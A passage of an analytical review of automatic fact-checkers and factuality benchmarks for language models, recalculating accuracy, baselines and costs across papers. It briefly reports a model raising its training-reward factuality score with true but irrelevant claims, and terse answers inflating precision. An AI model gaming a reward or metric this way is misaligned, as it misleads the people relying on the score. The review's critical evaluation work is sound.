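The majority vote comes from the outline code by Wang and colleagues. In the first case, the five irrelevant passages outnumber the three that support the claim, so the verdict is "not enough evidence". Without them, the verdict would have been "true" by three votes to two. A verifier that takes a majority vote therefore needs a retriever that returns few irrelevant passages.

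OpenFactCheck's language model verifier can use its own knowledge as well as the passages. The prompt instructs the model to give several pieces of evidence when it calls a text false, but not when it calls a text true. This probably reduces false alarms, but it may let false claims pass when the search finds little.

FIRE can look for better evidence before giving a verdict, but it has no label for a claim that remains unsettled. Xie and colleagues examined 135 wrong verdicts and attributed 30 to missing, insufficient or inaccurate evidence. Another 15 concerned debatable topics, such as whether Japanese immigrants brought fortune cookies to San Francisco. In 8 cases the model was too strict. For example, it treated "Word-Cross Puzzle" and "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" as different games.

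A third label would help with some of these claims, but it would not improve the evidence. Xie and colleagues used two labels so that they could compare results across datasets, some of which originally also had labels for uncertain claims. They acknowledge that two labels may not capture the complexity of real claims, and they plan to add finer ones.

### What Loki's accuracy test leaves out

Li and colleagues designed Loki to help people judge claims, but they tested it as an automatic checker. To compare it with systems that answer true or false, they counted a claim as true only if its score reached 0.8. They do not explain this choice or report results for other thresholds.

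With a score of 0.6, the claim about the Eiffel Tower counts as false at a threshold of 0.8 but as true at 0.5. Raising the threshold can catch more false claims but also rejects more true ones. The published accuracy figures therefore apply to Loki at one threshold, and another might suit a particular user better.

The test also scores Loki's verdicts without a user reviewing the evidence. On FacTool-QA, 47% of Loki's "false" verdicts were wrong, and it missed 30% of the false claims. A journalist who reads the evidence could dismiss many of the false alarms. The missed false claims are more of a problem, because people may not look closely at a claim that Loki has marked as well supported.

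A user study could measure this by giving some people Loki and others only a search engine, then comparing their accuracy and the time they took. It would need to include claims that Loki gets wrong, to test whether users notice. Li and colleagues report no such study and no results from the feedback form in Loki's interface. Their test measures how good Loki's suggestions are, but leaves open whether they help people make better decisions.

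Xie and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on FIRE, and recommend human review in legal, political and medical matters.

### How LLMEval scores a language model

LLMEval's 6,480 questions, together called FactQA, come from these seven datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | What it tests | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 3,369 | Recognising unanswerable questions | Exact match |
| Snowball | 1,500 | Avoiding a wrong first answer and its defence | Exact match |
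| FactScore-Bio | 683 | Writing biographies | Claim checker |
| FreshQA | 600 | Changing facts and false premises | GPT-4 as judge |
| FELM-WK | 184 | World knowledge | Claim checker |
| Factcheck-Bench | 94 | Open questions, some with false premises | Claim checker |
| FacTool-QA | 50 | General knowledge | Claim checker |

For FreshQA, GPT-4 marks an answer as correct only if every claim in it is true and up to date. The other four datasets ask for long answers, so LLMEval uses an automatic checker and reports the share of claims that the checker labels true. It evaluates answers to only 1,011 of the questions, or 16%, this way.

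Wang and colleagues also sort the questions by the kind of error each is likely to cause. A model makes a knowledge error when it lacks a fact or has learned a false one. It makes an over-commitment error when it accepts a false premise or sticks to its own earlier mistake, and a disability error when it cannot look up a fact that has changed.

The questions are spread unevenly across 482 subject areas. Mathematics has 612 questions and transportation 519, mainly because Snowball contributes 500 puzzles about prime numbers and 500 about flight connections. An average over all the questions would depend heavily on Snowball and SelfAware. Wang and colleagues avoid this by reporting results for each dataset separately.

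### The 2024 results

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. The table shows the models' scores on the questions that do not need a claim checker.

| Measure | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowball, prime numbers | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Snowball, US senators | 20.4% | 9.4% | 49.0% |
| Snowball, flight connections | 17.4% | 32.4% | 71.0% |
| SelfAware, accuracy | 74.6% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
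| SelfAware, unanswerable questions recognised | 30.3% | 30.1% | 21.6% |
| FreshQA, accuracy | 28.3% | 29.7% | 39.5% |

Snowball makes the model answer yes or no before it explains. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the models' lower scores on prime numbers mean they were consistently wrong. The published overall scores for Snowball are 14.5%, 19.5% and 34.5%. Each topic has 500 questions, so the overall scores should equal the averages of the topic scores, which are 14.5%, 13.9% and 40.1%. Some of the figures for LLaMA-2 13B and GPT-4 therefore appear to be wrong.

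The accuracy on SelfAware is less impressive than it looks, because a baseline that treats every question as answerable would score 69%. GPT-4 recognised only about a fifth of the unanswerable questions, fewer than either LLaMA-2 model did.

Wang and colleagues checked the long answers using FacTool with GPT-3.5 and Serper, at about two cents per claim. They estimated that between 89% and 94% of each model's claims were true, with GPT-4 highest, followed by LLaMA-2 13B and 7B. These results cover the 328 questions from FacTool-QA, FELM-WK and Factcheck-Bench, but not the biographies.

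GPT-4 also made the fewest false claims in total, partly because it wrote less. Its answers to all the FactQA questions averaged 82 words, compared with 122 for LLaMA-2 13B and 132 for LLaMA-2 7B. FacTool extracted about 1,600 claims from GPT-4's long answers and about 2,800 from each LLaMA-2 model's.

Many answers can contain an error even when most claims are true. On FacTool-QA, the LLaMA-2 answers contained about eight claims each. If 92% of claims are true and errors occur independently, about half of eight-claim answers contain at least one false claim.

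Wang and colleagues call the evaluation a proof of concept. They planned to add newer models, but neither of their papers includes scores for any, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### How checker errors change a model's score

A model's score depends on the mistakes of its checker as well as its own. Let *p* be the real share of true claims, *a* the share of true claims that the checker accepts, and *b* the share of false claims that it wrongly accepts. On average, the measured score is:

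measured score = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true claims and 35% of false ones. A model with 90% of its claims true scores 89%, and one with 80% true scores 83%. The models are still in the right order, but the gap between them has shrunk from ten points to six.

The order can also change if the checker makes different mistakes on each model's claims. The better model might write more about obscure people, so the checker finds less evidence and accepts only 80% of its true claims. Its score then falls to about 76%, below the weaker model's 83%.

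The LLMEval results show that such errors are hard to correct for. Wang and colleagues tested the same version of FacTool on human-labelled claims from ChatGPT's answers. On FacTool-QA, it accepted 59% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones. It therefore labelled about 49% of all the claims true, while human annotators labelled 76% true.

With those error rates, even a model that made no mistakes would score only 59%. Yet when LLaMA-2 and GPT-4 answered the same 50 questions, FacTool labelled about 89% or more of their claims true. Better answers cannot explain the difference. It may be because FacTool extracted its own claims in LLMEval, whereas the accuracy test used claims from the dataset, which may have been harder to verify. The two tests may also have differed in ways Wang and colleagues do not describe. We therefore cannot use the known error rates to correct the scores of 89%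 to 94%.

### How often VeriScore is right

Amatya and colleagues examined the errors of VeriScore, the checker they used to compare training methods. Two of them independently compared 300 claims with the evidence, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled. Like VeriScore, they counted a claim as unsupported when the evidence was inconclusive.

Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The checker had rejected many claims that its own evidence supported, so its scores were probably too low.

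The effect on a model's score could be large. If the audit's rates held for all the claims in the original Llama model's biographies, its factual precision would rise from 35% to about 57%:

0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57

This is only a rough illustration. The sample contained equal numbers of claims from several categories, so it does not represent a typical biography, and the rates leave out claims the annotators disagreed on.

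The annotators could not use their own knowledge or search for more evidence, so their audit measures how well VeriScore interprets its evidence. It does not detect true claims for which the search found no evidence. Counting those claims would raise the corrected figure further.

VeriScore can score answers too high as well as too low. In Wan and colleagues' study, it gave the long answers higher scores than the human labels did. A correction that works for one set of answers can therefore make another set's scores worse.

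### True claims that do not answer the question

A model can also raise its score with true claims that have little to do with the question. When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information about him. It then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factuality part of the model's training reward, because nearly all its claims had support.

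For each training method that produced long answers, between 36% and 46% of the biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim. VeriScore also gave credit for near-duplicates and for song titles that were not claims.

Amatya and colleagues then had a language model filter out irrelevant claims. For the models that wrote long answers, this lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual questions. The filter was too strict. Where the annotators agreed, they judged 99% of the claims it kept to be relevant, but only 55% of those it removed to be irrelevant. The real effect of irrelevant claims is therefore probably smaller than these figures.

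Answers with no claims also complicate scoring. A model trained with one method, FAITH, gave mostly one-word answers. On the general questions, its precision was 10% when Amatya and colleagues counted answers without claims as zero, and 78% when they excluded those answers. On biographies, it had the highest precision of all the models, although its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the original model.

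None of the five training methods significantly raised precision, as measured by VeriScore, above the original model's. The choices about evidence, relevance and empty answers often changed the scores more than the training did. Repeating the test can also change a score, because VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims in two runs for fewer than half of the answers.

Similar problems arise when a language model grades short answers. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as the judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA. LLMEval uses a language model judge for FreshQA, where GPT-4 graded its own answers.

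### When checkers rank texts differently

Using several checkers can show whether a ranking depends on one method. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It scores summaries from five datasets with FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact.

All four checkers gave the human summaries higher scores on average, by 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but none of the five models came first with every checker. The finding that human summaries were more factual is therefore better supported than any ranking of the models.

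Liu and colleagues ran all four checkers with GPT-5.4. This makes the checkers easier to compare, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they may share that model's mistakes. GPT-5.4 also checked its own summaries. In a separate test, models rated the summaries for faithfulness. Human summaries scored higher than those of each of the five models, but the lead over each model shrank when its ratings of its own summaries were included. The lead over Claude fell from 0.49 to 0.26 points on a five-point scale.

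The choice of evidence also affected how human and model summaries ranked. The checkers normally used both the original document and web pages. When Liu and colleagues allowed only the original document, the human summaries still led on four datasets. But on SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for general readers, the human summaries scored 0.689, while the models averaged 0.741.

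Liu and colleagues attribute this to background information that human writers add to help their readers. This information may be correct, but it isn't in the research paper, so the checkers count it as unsupported. When the checkers could use web pages again, the human summaries on SciNews regained their lead.

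## What the accuracy tests show and why they disagree

Researchers have tested Loki, FIRE and several other checkers on human-labelled claims in English. The scores are hard to compare across papers, even though the papers use the same measures and mostly the same dataset names. A dataset can differ from paper to paper, and the same checker can get different scores on the same claims.

None of the papers on Loki, OpenFactCheck and FIRE tests all three systems. OpenFactCheck is a framework with no accuracy score of its own, so its paper reports scores for other checkers.

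### The four datasets

The claims come from answers by ChatGPT and, for BingCheck, Microsoft's search chatbot.

| Dataset | Size of source | True claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 50 answers | 177 | 56 | 24% |
| FELM-WK | 184 answers | 385 | 147 | 28% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 94 answers | 472 | 159 | 25% |
| BingCheck | 3,623 claims | 3,581 | 42 | 1% |

Chern and colleagues built FacTool-QA from questions in sources such as Quora and TruthfulQA. ChatGPT answered the questions and split its answers into claims, which the researchers labelled. FELM-WK is the world-knowledge part of FELM, a 2023 benchmark that also covers mathematics, reasoning, science and writing.

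Wang and colleagues deliberately chose answers likely to contain errors for Factcheck-Bench. They started with 45 examples that they found in ChatGPT users' Twitter posts or brainstormed themselves. They then added answers to questions from Dolly-15k, a public dataset, but only if an automatic check supported less than a fifth of an answer's claims. Of the 94 answers in the final set, 61 contain factual errors.

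Ten annotators, working in pairs, labelled the claims. For 222 of the 661 factual claims, an automatic search did not return enough evidence, so they searched by hand. A checker may not find the evidence they found.

Factcheck-Bench also has 47 claims that are not labelled true or false. The annotators could not settle 30 of them, such as one about the most popular brand of bottled water in Israel. Another 16 are opinions, and one is not a claim.

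BingCheck originally labelled claims as supported, partially supported, not supported or refuted. Xie and colleagues count partially supported claims as true and leave out those labelled "not supported". They test FIRE on all 42 refuted claims but only 100 of the 3,581 true ones, so that the true claims do not dominate the results.

### The published scores

The table gives the F1 score for true claims, then for false claims. The checkers used GPT-4o unless the table names another model, and Perplexity.ai used its own model.

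| Reported by | Checker | FacTool-QA | Factcheck-Bench | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Factcheck-GPT (GPT-4) | 0.88 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.49 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Perplexity.ai | 0.85 / 0.43 | 0.83 / 0.53 | 0.79 / 0.35 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Loki | 0.85 / 0.60 | 0.84 / 0.63 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | FacTool | 0.78 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.61 | – | – |
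| Xie and colleagues | FIRE | 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.68 |
| Xie and colleagues | FIRE (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.87 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Xie and colleagues | SAFE | 0.90 / 0.71 | – | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.65 |
| Xie and colleagues | FacTool | 0.84 / 0.58 | – | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.56 |
| Xie and colleagues | Factcheck-GPT | 0.84 / 0.60 | – | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.59 |

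FIRE scores higher than Loki on FacTool-QA mainly because it wrongly rejected fewer true claims, about 21 of the 177 compared with about 35 for Loki. The two caught almost the same number of false claims, about 40 of the 56 for FIRE and 39 for Loki. Loki's high threshold for calling a claim true may explain some of its additional wrong rejections.

FIRE and SAFE are even closer. Xie and colleagues compared the checkers on 18 measures. FIRE with GPT-4o came first on seven, and SAFE with the same model came first on six. SAFE had the higher false-class F1 on two of the three datasets. These results suggest that FIRE is about as accurate as SAFE, but do not show that it is more accurate.

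Every checker in the table scores lower on false claims than on true ones, except FacTool on FELM-WK. Wang and colleagues conclude from similar results that false claims are harder to judge, but F1 tends to be lower for the rarer class even when a checker judges both classes equally well. A checker that judged 80% of each class correctly on FacTool-QA would have an F1 of 0.86 for true claims and 0.66 for false ones. In Li and colleagues' test, FacTool judged a larger share of false claims correctly (77%) than of true ones (69%).

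### One checker, several scores

FacTool is useful for comparing the tests because several teams have run it on the same 233 claims from FacTool-QA. Hong, Luo and Wan (2025), in *EMULATE*, ran it with GPT-4.1 alongside their own new checker. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Reported by | Model | True claims recognised (of 177) | False claims caught (of 56) | F1, true | F1, false |
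|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chern and colleagues | ChatGPT | 130 | 43 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Chern and colleagues | GPT-4 | 151 | 45 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 104 | 47 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 122 | 43 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4o | 143 | 37 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 149 | 41 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The oldest GPT-4 result, from FacTool with its original settings, is also the best. Its false-class F1 was 0.71, compared with the 0.68 and 0.60 that the FIRE and Loki papers report for their own tools. Chern and colleagues do not report the 0.71 figure, but it can be calculated from their precision and recall for true claims.

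Li and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both ran FacTool with GPT-4o and the Serper search service, but FacTool recognised about 21 more true claims and caught about six fewer false ones in Xie and colleagues' test than in Li and colleagues'. The tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated during 2024, and the search results had probably changed between them.

The researchers may also have adapted the program differently to accept ready-made claims. Hong and colleagues say they made small changes to the code of FacTool, Factcheck-GPT and SAFE to do this.

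Another team might therefore get a different score for a rival tool than the one a paper reports. Loki would have come second if its developers had used the original GPT-4 result for FacTool instead of running FacTool themselves.

### Shared names, different tests

All three papers use Factcheck-Bench, but differently. The Loki paper lists 206 false claims, which equals the dataset's 159 false claims plus the 47 that are neither true nor false. The FIRE paper leaves out those 47. FIRE was also tuned on this dataset.

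The published scores confirm that Li and colleagues counted the 47 claims as false. Precision for true claims and recall for both classes are enough to work out the ratio of false to true claims in a test:

false ÷ true = true-class recall × (1 ÷ true-class precision − 1) ÷ (1 − false-class recall)

For Loki, this gives 0.83 × (1 ÷ 0.84 − 1) ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 0.44. The ratio is 206 ÷ 472 = 0.44 with the 47 claims and 159 ÷ 472 = 0.34 without them.

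The same calculation gives about 0.23 for Perplexity.ai and 0.39 for Factcheck-GPT, although both appear in the same table as Loki. Their scores are identical to those in the OpenFactCheck paper, so Li and colleagues probably copied them. The table therefore seems to combine results from three versions of the test.

Counting an opinion as false rewards a checker for rejecting it. FIRE's false-class F1 is 0.66 without the 47 claims. Counting them as false would lower it to an estimated 0.62 if FIRE rejected them as often as it rejects true claims, or raise it to about 0.70 if FIRE rejected them as often as it rejects false ones. Loki's 0.63 is within this range, so the published scores do not show which system is better on Factcheck-Bench.

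The versions of FELM-WK differ even more. Wang and colleagues use 532 separate claims, while Xie and colleagues use 184 claims, left unsplit to preserve the context. FELM-WK has 184 questions, so each unsplit claim is probably a whole answer. One mistake can make a whole answer false, which would explain why the share of false items rises from 28% to 46%.

BingCheck shows how much the balance of true and false claims affects test scores. FIRE with GPT-4o caught about 28 of its 42 false claims and wrongly rejected 12 of its 100 true ones, for a false-class F1 of 0.68. The table shows how the results would change with more true claims if FIRE made mistakes at the same rates.

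| True claims in the test | False alarms | Precision, false class | F1, false class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, as in Xie and colleagues' test | 12 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 160, as in Hong and colleagues' test | 19 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 3,581, as in the full dataset | 430 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

With the full dataset, about 15 out of 16 warnings would be false alarms. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to how useful FIRE's warnings would be on text with very few errors.

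Hong and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.63 for FIRE on BingCheck, exactly the score expected from the change in balance. They also left out partially supported claims, which Xie and colleagues count as true.

### Recalculating the constant baselines

If a baseline gives every claim the same label, such as "true", its scores depend only on the number of true and false claims, so anyone can recalculate them.

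| Test | "Always true", true-class F1: printed | Recalculated | "Always false", false-class F1: printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA, 177 true and 56 false | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Factcheck-Bench, 472 and 159 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Factcheck-Bench, 472 and 206 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| FELM-WK, 385 and 147 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| FELM-WK, 99 and 85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
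| BingCheck, 100 and 42 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The printed baselines for Factcheck-Bench do not match the published counts. The "always true" baseline has a printed precision of 0.81, but the counts give 0.75 without the 47 extra claims and 0.70 with them. The 0.81 figure first appeared in the Factcheck-Bench paper, and the OpenFactCheck and Loki papers repeat it. It may come from an earlier version of the dataset.

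Loki's true-class F1 of 0.84 is below the baseline's printed score of 0.88 but above the recalculated 0.82. On false claims, the recalculation shrinks Loki's lead over "always false" from 0.30 to 0.16.

For FELM-WK, Xie and colleagues report a precision of 0.72 for the "always true" baseline, which labels every claim true. This matches a count of individual claims, of which 385 out of 532 are true, but their counts of 99 true and 85 false items give 0.54. These figures come from the February 2025 revision of the preprint, so they are worth checking against the conference version before being cited.

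None of the checkers has a much higher false-class F1 on the unsplit FELM-WK items than the recalculated "always false" baseline. The baseline scores 0.63, the same as FIRE with GPT-4o, while SAFE scores 0.65 and FacTool 0.64. FIRE with GPT-4o-mini scores 0.53.

The checkers are still more useful than the "always false" dummy, which rejects every true item. FIRE with GPT-4o judged about 71% of the items correctly, compared with 46% for the dummy. False-class F1 makes a checker that rejects everything look better than it is when a dataset is almost evenly balanced.

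Comparing scores across the two versions can be misleading. Factcheck-GPT had a higher false-class F1 on the unsplit items (0.61) than on the separate claims (0.49), but it did worse relative to the "always false" baseline. It scored 0.02 below that baseline on the unsplit items and 0.06 above it on the separate claims.

### Later tests by other teams

Hong and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, did not help develop any of the three systems. Their results are therefore an independent check on the scores in the FIRE paper, although they used a newer model. The table compares F1 scores for the false class.

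| Checker | FacTool-QA, Xie and colleagues | FacTool-QA, Hong and colleagues | BingCheck, Xie and colleagues | BingCheck, Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| FIRE | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

FIRE's scores held up well in Hong and colleagues' tests. On Factcheck-Bench, it had a false-class F1 of 0.68 with GPT-4.1, compared with 0.66 in its own paper with GPT-4o. SAFE's scores fell sharply, and the different balance of claims explains only about 0.05 of its drop on BingCheck. FIRE beat SAFE on false claims in all three of Hong and colleagues' tests, but in only one of the three in FIRE's own paper.

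EMULATE, Hong and colleagues' own checker, had the highest F1 for both classes on all three datasets. It ranks search results by relevance and credibility, reads the pages and searches again if it needs more evidence. On Factcheck-Bench, it wrongly rejected fewer true claims than FIRE (about 52, compared with 90) but also caught fewer false ones (about 114, compared with 129). FIRE may therefore suit someone who cares more about finding errors than avoiding false alarms.

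*MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that stores evidence and reuses it for related claims. The paper labels all its scores for four rival systems as GPT-4o results, but many match earlier published figures. For example, the FacTool-QA scores for SAFE and FIRE are the same as those Hong and colleagues obtained with GPT-4.1. Cao and colleagues therefore appear to have reused published scores, some from a different model.

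This affects the MERMAID paper's comparison with FIRE. The paper reports that MERMAID with GPT-4o raises macro-F1 on FacTool-QA from FIRE's 0.77 to 0.80, but the FIRE paper's own GPT-4o results give FIRE 0.79. On BingCheck, those results put FIRE at about 0.78, slightly ahead of MERMAID's 0.77.

Using a newer or larger model can affect scores more than choosing between two similar checkers. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) tested FIRE on FELM-WK with three models. FIRE scored at least 0.17 higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash than with Mistral 7B on each reported measure, while the scores with the two Gemini models differed by 0.01.

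Neither Hong and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested Loki, so the evidence for its accuracy still comes from its developers.

### Which differences could be chance

FacTool-QA has only 56 false claims, so a few lucky or unlucky verdicts can change a score noticeably. FIRE caught 71% of them. The usual 95% margin of error for this figure is:

1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 56) ≈ 0.12

FIRE's rate on similar claims could therefore be between about 59% and 83%. The margin for false-class F1, which also depends on false alarms, is about 0.09. The table includes margins for the differences between scores, calculated the same way.

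| Test | Comparison | Difference in false-class F1 | Approximate margin | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | FIRE and Loki | 0.08 | 0.12 | No |
| FacTool-QA | SAFE and FIRE, both in the FIRE paper | 0.03 | 0.12 | No |
| FacTool-QA | FacTool in the original paper (GPT-4) and in the Loki paper | 0.15 | 0.11 | Yes |
| FacTool-QA | FIRE and Perplexity.ai | 0.25 | 0.15 | Yes |
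| FacTool-QA | Loki and "always false" | 0.21 | 0.09 | Yes |
| BingCheck | FIRE and SAFE, both run by Hong and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Factcheck-Bench | EMULATE and FIRE, both run by Hong and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.07 | No |

Loki and FIRE both do clearly better on FacTool-QA than a baseline that always gives the same answer, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The evidence that FIRE raises fewer false alarms is slightly stronger. FIRE recognised 88% of true claims and Loki 80%, a gap just outside the margin of error.

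These margins are rough. They treat the claims as independent, but FacTool-QA's 233 claims come from only 50 answers, and a checker that misidentifies one answer's subject may get several claims wrong. The real uncertainty is therefore larger. But two checkers tested on the same claims often get the same ones wrong, which makes the difference between their scores more reliable. Comparing their verdicts claim by claim would give a better estimate.

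### Why FIRE's verdicts were wrong

The table shows how many of the 135 wrong verdicts in Xie and colleagues' error analysis came from each dataset. The counts closely match those expected from FIRE's GPT-4o-mini scores.

| Cause | FELM-WK | FacTool-QA | BingCheck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty claim or gold label | 33 | 8 | 3 | 44 |
| Missing or wrong knowledge | 15 | 21 | 14 | 50 |
| Faulty or overly strict reasoning | 11 | 8 | 7 | 26 |
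| Debatable topic | 7 | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 45 | 24 | 135 |

Half of the errors on FELM-WK come from the dataset. In 12 cases, the item was not a claim. One was just the name "Elvis Presley", which may have been a sensible answer to a question but cannot be true or false by itself. Another 11 items were unclear or subjective, and 10 probably had the wrong gold label.

FIRE got 66 of the 184 FELM-WK items wrong, an accuracy of 64%. Leaving out the 33 faulty items would raise this to 78%. But Xie and colleagues reviewed only the errors, and some items scored as correct may also be faulty, so the real improvement could be smaller.

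On FacTool-QA, the largest problem was knowledge, especially missing or inaccurate evidence, which accounted for 15 of the 45 errors. Xie and colleagues note that some supposedly atomic claims contain several facts, and a search may find evidence for only some of them. They suggest splitting these claims further, into claims that each contain one to three pieces of information.

Cao and colleagues found more problems with the labels. They reviewed 166 cases from FacTool-QA, BingCheck and Factcheck-Bench in which their system disagreed with the gold label:

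| Gold label | System's verdict | Cases | System right | Label right | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | 122 | 67 | 40 | 15 |
| True | False | 44 | 22 | 15 | 7 |

They sided with their system in 54% of the cases and with the gold label in 33%. One claim labelled "false" says that the US judge William O. Douglas was still alive in 1980. He died in January of that year, so the claim was true for a few weeks. The verdict on other disputed claims depends on a missing date or a vague word, such as "significant" in a claim about Mexico's Protestant populations.

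This review may be too favourable to MERMAID, because Cao and colleagues were judging their own system and used the evidence it had found. Xie and colleagues did not attribute any of FIRE's errors on FacTool-QA to a wrong label. But *DeepFact* also reports disagreements with Factcheck-Bench's labels, so more than one team has questioned benchmark labels.

Wrong labels limit how high even a perfect checker can score. If the three datasets contain 257 claims labeled false, as Xie and colleagues' versions do, Cao and colleagues' review implies that about a quarter of those labels are wrong. A checker that agreed with every correction in the review, and with the gold label everywhere else, would have a false-class F1 of only about 0.81.

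## What a check costs in money and time

The accuracy tests do not clearly show which of the better checkers is most accurate, so the choice may depend on price and speed. The published costs are based on what model providers and search services charged in 2024. Counts of searches and tokens stay useful longer because anyone can multiply them by current prices.

### How FIRE's savings were calculated

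Xie and colleagues report that FIRE reduces model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5. Both figures come from a test of four checkers on the same 559 claims from FacTool-QA, FELM-WK and BingCheck. The searches per claim in the table are again estimates based on the search cost, at $0.00105 per search.

| Checker | Model | Model cost | Search cost | Searches per claim | Hours |
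|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | GPT-4o | $24.76 | $3.67 | 6.3 | 2.92 |
| FacTool | GPT-4o-mini | $1.49 | $3.67 | 6.3 | 2.34 |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4o | $21.41 | – | – | 4.25 |
| Factcheck-GPT | GPT-4o-mini | $1.28 | – | – | 4.09 |
| SAFE | GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 5.0 | 4.62 |
| SAFE | GPT-4o-mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 5.0 | 4.25 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 | 1.0 | 1.31 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o-mini | $0.14 | $0.20 | 0.3 | 1.25 |

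Factcheck-GPT has no search cost because it collects web pages with its own program.

The headline figures compare FIRE with the average of its rivals, all using GPT-4o-mini:

model savings = (1.49 + 1.28 + 0.43) ÷ 3 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7.6

search savings = (3.67 + 2.93) ÷ 2 ÷ 0.20 = 16.5

The paper's abstract gives both numbers without naming the model. With GPT-4o, or against SAFE alone, the savings are smaller:

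| FIRE compared with | Model cost, GPT-4o-mini | Search cost, GPT-4o-mini | Model cost, GPT-4o | Search cost, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of rivals | 7.6 times | 16.5 times | 5.2 times | 5.5 times |
| SAFE alone | 3.1 times | 14.7 times | 1.9 times | 4.9 times |

SAFE is the fairer comparison because it is the most similar to FIRE and has the lowest total cost among the other systems with a search cost. The search savings are smaller with GPT-4o because it makes about three times as many searches as GPT-4o-mini.

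The paper's main text names SerpAPI as the search service, but the caption of its cost table names Serper. The price is close to Serper's $0.001 and far below the $0.015 that SerpAPI charged. At that price, the search cost works out to exactly five searches per claim, the number SAFE is designed to run, so the conversion into searches is probably right.

FacTool's search count is harder to explain. It ran about 6.3 searches per claim in the FIRE paper's test, but 3.5 in the Loki paper's and about 3.3 in OpenFactCheck's. If it had run 3.5 in the FIRE paper's test too, FIRE's average search savings with GPT-4o-mini would be about 12-fold instead of 16.5-fold.

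Removing written reasoning from FIRE cut the model cost by about half, from $3.35 to $1.65 with GPT-4o and from $0.14 to $0.07 with GPT-4o-mini, and cut the time by more than half with both. With searches included, the total cost fell from $3.95 to $2.33 with GPT-4o but rose from $0.34 to $0.66 with GPT-4o-mini, which ran more searches without the reasoning.

### What a more expensive check buys

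Of the 559 claims, 183 are false and 376 are true. The costs and published recall figures together show roughly what each setup achieved for its price.

| Checker and model | Total cost | False claims caught | True claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.34 | 98 | 48 |
| SAFE, GPT-4o-mini | $3.36 | 110 | 75 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o | $3.95 | 114 | 47 |
| SAFE, GPT-4o | $9.27 | 119 | 51 |

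With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE caught about 12 more false claims than FIRE for an extra $3, but it also raised 27 more false alarms. Spending a similar amount on a better model for FIRE gave better results, catching 16 more false claims without adding false alarms.

The most expensive models improved FIRE's results only slightly. On the 631 claims of Factcheck-Bench, false-class F1 was 0.67 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.69 with o1-preview, while the model bill rose from $0.19 to $145.66. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 766-fold difference in cost. With search included, the totals are $0.63 and $146.46, about a 230-fold difference.

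The open model LLaMA 3.1 8B cost about 21 times as much to run as GPT-4o-mini and had a lower F1. Xie and colleagues ran it on a graphics processor that they priced at $0.79 an hour, and the job cost $3.95.

### Loki and FacTool

Li and colleagues compared Loki with FacTool, running both with GPT-4o and Serper. The table gives averages per claim, with standard deviations after the ± sign. Prompt tokens are the text sent to the model, and completion tokens are the text it writes.

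| | Loki | FacTool |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 4.2 ± 2.6 | 3.5 ± 2.3 |
| Prompt tokens | 6,518 ± 4,055 | 1,895 ± 911 |
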